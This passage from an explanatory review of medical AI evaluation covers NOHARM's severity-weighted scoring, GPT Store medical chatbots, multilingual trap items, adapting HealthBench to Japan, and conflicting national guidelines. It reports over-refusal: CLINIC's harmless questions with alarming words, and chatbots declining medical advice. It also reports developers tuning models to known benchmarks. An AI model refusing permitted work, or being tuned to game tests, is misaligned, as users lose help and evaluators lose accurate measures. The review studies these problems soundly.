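A rating of 7 or more means that the doctor should take the action, so leaving it out is an error of omission. Recommending an action rated 3 or less is an error of commission. Errors are mild at ratings of 3 and 7, moderate at 2 and 8, and severe at 1 and 9, but an error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so. Severe errors have a weight of 24, moderate errors 8, and mild errors 1.

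Here is how the scoring would work for the swollen calf, with invented ratings:

| Possible action | Rating | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound scan of the leg today | 9 | 24 | Included | Left out |
| Warning to call an ambulance if breathless | 8 | 8 | Left out | Included |
| Review of the contraceptive pill | 7 | 1 | Included | Included |
| Course of antibiotics | 3 | 1 | Included | Left out |

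Recall is the weighted share of the appropriate actions that an answer includes. For A, this is 25/33, or 76%. Precision is the weighted share of an answer's listed recommendations that are appropriate, which for A is 25/26, or 96%. The final score, called F1, combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A scores 85%. B recommends nothing inappropriate, so its precision is 100%, but without the scan its recall is only 9/33 and its F1 is 43%. Graders who looked only for bad advice would have preferred B.

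In the current version, from July 2026, systems made at least one potentially severe error in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases. Recommending nothing would result in such an error in 37% of cases. This implies that in roughly 37 of the 100 cases, the physicians unanimously considered at least one omission severe. The rates describe the harm that could happen if a doctor followed the answer and did nothing else, not how often patients were injured.

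Omissions accounted for most of the severe errors, but some of these omissions are debatable because the AI grader often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. For example, a specialist who tells a colleague to start a blood thinner might reasonably assume that the colleague will arrange follow-up.

The scoring also penalizes long lists only slightly. Dropping the antibiotics would raise A's score by less than two points, while adding the missing warning would raise it by nearly 14. Wu and colleagues found that a length penalty barely changed the ranking. However, they report this result for answers to a prompt that asked for about 200 words, which had already limited the differences in length.

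Each case also has ten variants that change details that should not affect the advice, so the 1,100 items are far from independent. With the reported intraclass correlations of 0.5 to 0.85, the design-effect formula from the triage test gives an effective sample size of about 115 to 185 cases. A gap of two percentage points between leading systems could come from two or three cases.

### Whether NOHARM follows other benchmarks

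NOHARM's rankings only partly follow ordinary benchmark scores. In the December 2025 version, which covered 31 models, safety correlated with scores on GPQA-Diamond, a test of advanced science questions (0.61), and on LMArena, a ranking based on users' votes (0.64), so either one accounts for about 40% of the variation in safety. MedQA scores had no significant correlation with safety or with how complete a model's plans were.

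The current version ranks clinical tools above general-purpose models as a group, which agrees with Feng and colleagues but not with the NYU study. General-purpose models proposed the list of actions and graded the answers, so any resulting bias would probably have worked against the clinical tools. Some of the authors have paid roles at Google, whose Gemini models did the grading, but graders from other companies gave similar results.

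General-purpose models did best when the prompt asked for a complete plan, while many clinical tools did better without that request. Clinical products also scored lower when the researchers tested them by hand than when they used an API. The prompt for the hand tests asked for a complete plan in about 200 words, which may partly explain the lower scores, but the difference still makes the NYU team's use of websites look more important.

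Vendors have been quick to use the results. *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI* (Mullie, 2026) promotes Doximity's product, which Fortune (2026) reported had come first. AMBOSS, in *Independent benchmark* (2026), says that its own tool, LiSA, came first, with an F1 of 86.15% and the 2.9% rate of severe errors. More than one system can rank first because NOHARM has several measures, prompts and methods of access.

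OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, objected in Fortune that a rigorous study would not let "AIs with perfect memories" ask for re-tests. Wu and colleagues report that one system's makers asked for a re-test because they had been updating it, and the paper shows both results. Nadler's objection is reasonable, because a company could keep the questions from the first test. A re-test should use new cases, and every company should have the same right to one.

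### A comparison both sides could accept

OpenEvidence and the NYU researchers could agree on a test before either knew the result. An outside group would draw equal numbers of questions from OpenEvidence, a hospital's general chatbot, and written referrals to specialists, which belong to neither side. Either side could reject an ambiguous question, but only before any system had answered it. The group would report results for each of the three sources separately.

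Each company would choose its version, settings and instructions in advance. The testers would collect all the answers on the same day, through the website and, where possible, the API. They would save screenshots so that nobody could later blame a copying error.

The outside group would also recruit and pay the physicians, match them to the questions by specialty, and balance the number of regular users of each product. One set of physicians would grade the answers as plain text, another would grade the same text with citations in a common format, and a third would grade the answers as they appeared on each product's screen. Afterwards, each physician would guess which product each answer came from. If they guessed no better than chance, their recognizing the products could not explain the result.

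Before seeing any answers, other specialists would list the necessary and harmful actions for each case, as in NOHARM. If a system later proposed a sensible action that wasn't on the list, they would add it without knowing which system proposed it. The graders would score each answer alone for accuracy, completeness, safety and clarity before choosing between two answers. This would show whether the two ways of grading produce different winners. A product that won on preference but left out critical actions more often would not count as the overall winner.

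The two sides would also have to agree on how large a difference matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a win difference d at the usual 5% level, the number of comparisons needed is about

n = 7.84 × (w + l − d²) / d²

where w and l are the shares of wins and losses. If 40% of comparisons are ties and a difference of 10 points matters, n is about 463. A separate verdict on each of the three question sources would take about 1,390 comparisons between OpenEvidence and one general-purpose model. Physicians in Feng and colleagues' study completed an average of 7.8 comparisons each, so the plain-text part would need about 180 physicians. The other two displays would each need as many again for an equally precise result. The outside group would publish all the questions, answers and ratings, whichever side won.

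## Carrying the tests to other systems, languages and fields

A tester who borrows a published test may want its procedure, its questions or its ranking of systems. In the example of the woman with the swollen calf, the procedure might be to compare free-text answers with multiple-choice ones. The question is her vignette with its reference label, and the ranking is the order in which the systems finished. A hospital in Osaka could reuse the procedure unchanged, but it would have to check the question against Japanese practice and would need evidence that the ranking still held.

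### Testing custom chatbots through a browser

OpenAI's GPT Store lists custom chatbots, which are versions of ChatGPT that a developer has given a name, a description, hidden instructions and sometimes extra tools. Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood identified 6,233 medical chatbots in the store in January 2026 (*Do No Harm?*, 2026). They sampled 1,500, including the 1,000 with the most conversations, and compared them with ten open medical models.

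The procedure came from ordinary model testing. The researchers apparently gave every chatbot the same MedQA case five times and scored the answers automatically. But they had to use the website, through a program that operated a browser, and OpenAI's limits allowed about 100 prompts every three hours. At that rate, 7,500 prompts take at least nine days, during which a developer could rewrite a chatbot's instructions or OpenAI could change the model behind it.

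Some of the scoring did not suit a product. One measure, semantic entropy, uses the probability that a model gave each word. The researchers say they left such probabilities out because ordinary users can't see them, so it is unclear how they calculated the measure. Five chatbots scored zero for accuracy because they declined to give medical advice, but declining is a different failing from giving false advice.

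The researchers couldn't read the chatbots' hidden instructions, so they assessed what the developers had published. An AI grader compared each chatbot's name, description and suggested questions with OpenAI's usage policies, and flagged 49.8% of the sample. The algorithm that set the cut-off for flagging would have split any scores into two groups, but expert reviewers largely agreed with it on borderline cases (kappa 0.82). Of the 6,233 chatbots, 170 could exchange data with outside services, and only 73 of those had a privacy policy that anyone could open. A test of the underlying model alone would have missed both the apparent policy violations and the lack of accessible privacy policies.

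The accuracy results are harder to use. The custom chatbots averaged 0.92 out of 1 and the open models 0.46, but the open models dated from 2022 to 2024, so the gap may mostly reflect their age. If every chatbot answered the same single case, the scores are also weak evidence of how the chatbots would handle other patients.

Ordinary ChatGPT would have been a better comparison. A tester could give it and the custom chatbots the same cases on the same days, and the difference would estimate how much the developers' instructions and tools had improved or worsened the results. Repeating a few cases at the start and end of testing would help reveal an unannounced update.

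### Trap items in fifteen languages

*CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) contains 28,800 test items, divided equally among 15 languages. Some are trap items like those in Med-HALT, including nonsensical questions and confident suggestions of a wrong answer. The items are based on MedlinePlus, a US government health website with professional translations. GPT-4o wrote each question in English, then used the English passage and its translation to write a version in the other language.

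This is close to a matched comparison in which only the language changes. But it can't test a model's knowledge of another country's health system, because a question in Swahili is still based on American health information.

Models generally performed worse in languages with less text online than in widely used ones. In one test, researchers told models to say so if they were unsure of an answer, and counted how often they did. The small model Phi-4-mini scored 91% in Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali but 25% in Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali.

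However, a program counted expressions of doubt by searching for set phrases such as "unsure", so it could miss doubt expressed in other words or in Hausa. Native speakers would need to read a sample of the answers before anyone could attribute the whole drop to the model. A model could also score well by expressing doubt about everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 73% in English and 99% in Arabic, but this does not show that it gives better medical advice in Arabic.

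CLINIC does test for excessive refusal, using harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as "kill cancer cells". Gemini 2.5 Pro refused fewer than 1% of these in the high-resource and low-resource language groups, but 9% in the middle group. Testing only in English would have missed this. These questions don't fully control for the nonsensical ones, because they don't show whether a model also objects to real diseases with unfamiliar names.

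### Fitting HealthBench to Japan

HealthBench's rubrics raise a different problem, because a perfectly translated criterion can still reflect another country's medical practice. In *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) machine-translated all 5,000 conversations into Japanese and graded the answers against the English rubrics. GPT-4.1 scored 44.6%, compared with the 47.9% OpenAI had reported for the original.

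The researchers then asked Gemini 2.5 Flash which parts of HealthBench would suit Japan. It judged 82% of the conversations suitable, but only 39% of what the paper calls criteria. Each of these criteria labels seems to cover a whole rubric, because the paper's counts add up to 5,000, one per conversation, and HealthBench has nearly ten times as many criteria. If a rubric has ten criteria and each has an independent 9% chance of needing a change, 61% of rubrics will need at least one change and only 39% will pass. No physician checked the labels.

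*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that involved physicians throughout, adapted 79 patient conversations and their 1,022 criteria. A language model proposed changes and cited Japanese sources, a specialist accepted or revised them, and two other physicians reviewed the result. The specialists had to write only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch. The plan allowed about one hour of physician time per conversation, which is little enough that other hospitals could copy the procedure.

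The two studies give these examples of criteria that did not fit:

| What the original criterion expected | Why it did not fit Japan |
|---|---|
| Brazilian emergency numbers | The number for an ambulance is 119 |
| American stages of high blood pressure | Japan's hypertension society defines its own |
| Enoxaparin, a blood thinner, while a patient pauses warfarin | The adapted version expects unfractionated heparin |
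| Advice on using clobetasol, a strong steroid, for a short time without supervision | Clobetasol requires a prescription |
| Protein from foods such as tempeh, cottage cheese and Greek yogurt | GPT-4.1 suggested tofu and natto, and got no credit |

The emergency numbers come from a conversation about acute chest pain, originally in Brazilian Portuguese. Claude Opus 5.5 told the Japanese user to call 119 and not to drive. This answer scored 51% against the translated rubric and 84% against the adapted one. The criterion about calling for help was worth nine points. Eighteen models answered three times each. None of the 54 answers met the translated version of this criterion, while 48 met the adapted version. The other six recommended an ambulance or an emergency department without giving the number.

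Substituting local names isn't always enough. In a case about cough syrup, changing only the drug's name would have penalised a true statement about the Japanese product, because its ingredients differ. The reviewers also caught a criterion that named a Japanese institution as the provider of a service that doesn't exist in Japan.

To measure the effect of the rubric alone, Hisada and colleagues graded the same answers with the translated and the adapted rubrics in the 44 conversations that had not changed. The verdict changed for 17.7% of the reworded criteria and, because the AI grader is inconsistent, for 7.3% of the criteria with identical text. Among the reworded criteria, the rate was 10.7% for those the language model had only retranslated, 25.5% for those it had rebuilt for Japan and 28.3% for those later reviewers had changed. Physicians had checked the grader on the adapted rubrics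 but not on the translated wording, so some of the changes may be grading errors.

Even so, most of the ranking stayed the same. The correlation between the two orders (Kendall's tau) was 0.817, which means 14 of the 153 pairs of models swapped places. But the 18 models ranged from small open ones to leading commercial ones, and models that different are easy to keep in order. Seven models scored between 38% and 42% on the translated version, and 8 of the 21 pairs among them swapped. A Japanese hospital could use the translated test to reject very weak models, but not to choose between models with similar scores.

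The adaptation also corrected mistakes in the original HealthBench. More than a third of the problems the physicians corrected were unrelated to Japan. One original criterion deducted eight points for desirable first-aid advice, and one rubric both rewarded and penalised stopping the same medicine. Testers who translate a benchmark inherit such errors. The adapted scores are also not comparable with the original English ones.

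### When national guidelines conflict

A reference label can be correct in one country and wrong in another. Suppose a vignette describes a patient with a suspected stroke and asks which scan to order first. US practice favours CT, which quickly rules out bleeding so that doctors can give a clot-dissolving drug. French practice puts more emphasis on early MRI, which shows more about the cause and the likely outcome. If the label is "CT", a model that recommends MRI is marked wrong, although a French radiologist might also choose MRI.

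In *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 vignettes on which a US guideline conflicts with one from France, Britain, Canada or Europe as a whole. They tested OpenAI's o3, the French model Mistral Large and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 on these vignettes without telling them which guideline to use. Each model followed the US guideline in 27 of the 30, so its answers would score 90% if graded against the US guidelines but at most 10% if graded against the others.

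That preference is not necessarily an error, because the vignettes didn't say where the patient was. The researchers repeated them in French, and the models still followed the US guideline in 24 to 26 cases, but French is a poor clue to the country when the competing guideline is British. The better evidence comes from prompts that named the guideline to follow:

| Model | US guideline named | Other guideline named | Other guideline, with web search | Other guideline, with its full text |
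|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 26/30 | 9/30 | 15/30 | 26/30 |
| o3 | 23/30 | 11/30 | 24/30 | 27/30 |
| Mistral Large | 24/30 | 9/30 | 19/30 | 24/30 |

Supplying the text removed most of the gap, which suggests that the models could apply the foreign guidelines but did not know them well. But Bazerbachi and colleagues ran the prompts that only named the guideline through an API, and tested web search and the full text on the companies' websites, where the system may have differed. Running the name-only prompts on the websites too would separate the effect of the text from any effect of the website.

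The 30 vignettes also cover only topics where guidelines disagree, so the results don't show how often a French doctor would receive unsuitable advice. Testers can still use the method for any pair of countries by finding a conflict between their guidelines, keeping the patient the same, changing only the named guideline and checking whether the answer changes with it.

### Fresh questions and comparable scores

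Questions can also become outdated. CLINIC uses questions about drugs approved in 2025, after the models were trained, to test whether models admit ignorance. A model trained later may answer these questions correctly, but the test would count those answers as failures.

Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that developers tune their models to well-known benchmarks, a less familiar problem than leaked questions. They propose generating new versions of the questions during the test. Their program alters a question that a model has answered correctly, then uses the model's new answer to choose the next alteration, for up to five rounds. On MedQA, the median model ended up changing 94% of its correct answers to wrong ones.

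That figure measures how often a determined search finds a failure, not how often the model fails in everyday use. If a model had an independent 40% chance of failing each altered question, it would have a 92% chance of failing at least once in five attempts.

The method also makes models harder to compare. Each model starts with 100 questions that it got right, and its answers determine what comes next, so no two models get the same test. OpenAI's o4-mini failed on 69% of its questions and the open models on 98%, but part of that gap could come from differences in the questions.

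A tester can keep the questions somewhat fresh and still compare models by generating a new set before each round and giving it to every model. To compare results across rounds, the tester can also rerun an old model on the new set. An open model stored on the tester's own computer works well because no company can update it. If that model scored 80% last year and 74% on the new set, the new questions are about six points harder for it, and a new model's 82% corresponds to roughly 88% on last year's set. This correction is approximate because the increase in difficulty may not be the same for every model.

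A test's ranking of models may not hold for a different task, even if its questions stay the same. Pan and colleagues found that MedGemma, Google's open medical model, ranked higher on HealthBench than on MedQA, while GPT-4o ranked much lower. The order of models therefore changed less when HealthBench moved to Japan than when the test switched from exam questions to conversations.

### Law, accounting and customer service

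Several of these procedures already work outside medicine. Most of BullshitBench's nonsense questions are not medical. Wang and colleagues compared APIs with chatbots on general benchmarks, using an answer key in place of a physician. Zhou and colleagues compared simulated customers with people on airline and retail tasks, where a tester can check the company's records to see, for example, whether the system changed the right booking.

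Tests that use fabricated entities would suit law particularly well. A tester could insert an invented court decision into a legal question and use a real but obscure decision as the control. To check whether a decision exists, the tester would have to search the official law reports and unpublished decisions, in place of the physicians' panel used in medicine. A lawyer would still have to judge whether a real decision supports the argument.

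Correct labels can also vary by country in other fields, such as accounting. US rules allow a company to value its inventory as if it had sold the newest items first, but international standards forbid this. Evaluators can use the text of the relevant standard as the reference label if they state in the question which standard applies.

### What to record for a rerun

Two reporting guidelines cover much of what another tester needs. TRIPOD-LLM applies to studies of language models in medicine generally, and CHART to studies of chatbots that give health advice. Neither makes a study sound, but both ask for details that authors often leave out. For the designs in this field, a usable record would include the following:

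| Item | What to write down |
|---|---|
| System | Exact model version, or the product, account type and country of access |
| Dates | Every day of testing, not just the month |
| Prompts | The full text, including system instructions, earlier messages and the required answer format |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning level, web search and memory |
| Runs | Answers per case, and whether each began in a new conversation |
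| Questions | The cases themselves, or the program and starting material that generated them |
| Reference label | Who set it, and the country, guideline and edition behind it |
| Grader | The people or model version, the grading prompt and settings, and the agreement with physicians |

Bazerbachi and colleagues, who followed TRIPOD-LLM, show why several of these details belong together. They identify OpenAI's model as "o3-2025-04-16", which specifies the version. They identify DeepSeek's only as "deepseek-reasoner", which has no date or number, so a reader needs the access dates of March 25 to 28, 2025 to work out which model answered. They also give the exact wording used to tell a model to follow a guideline.

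An AI grader should be tested and described as carefully as the system it grades. In *JHealthBench-L*, the AI grader that agreed best with physicians was Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning turned off. The same model agreed with them less when reasoning was set to low or medium, so anyone reproducing the scores would need to know the reasoning setting as well as the model's name.

Testers of a product should write "unknown" for any version, setting or instruction that the company does not disclose, and save every answer in full. If the scores change on a rerun, another tester can then grade the old and new answers together to see whether the product's advice changed or only the grading did.
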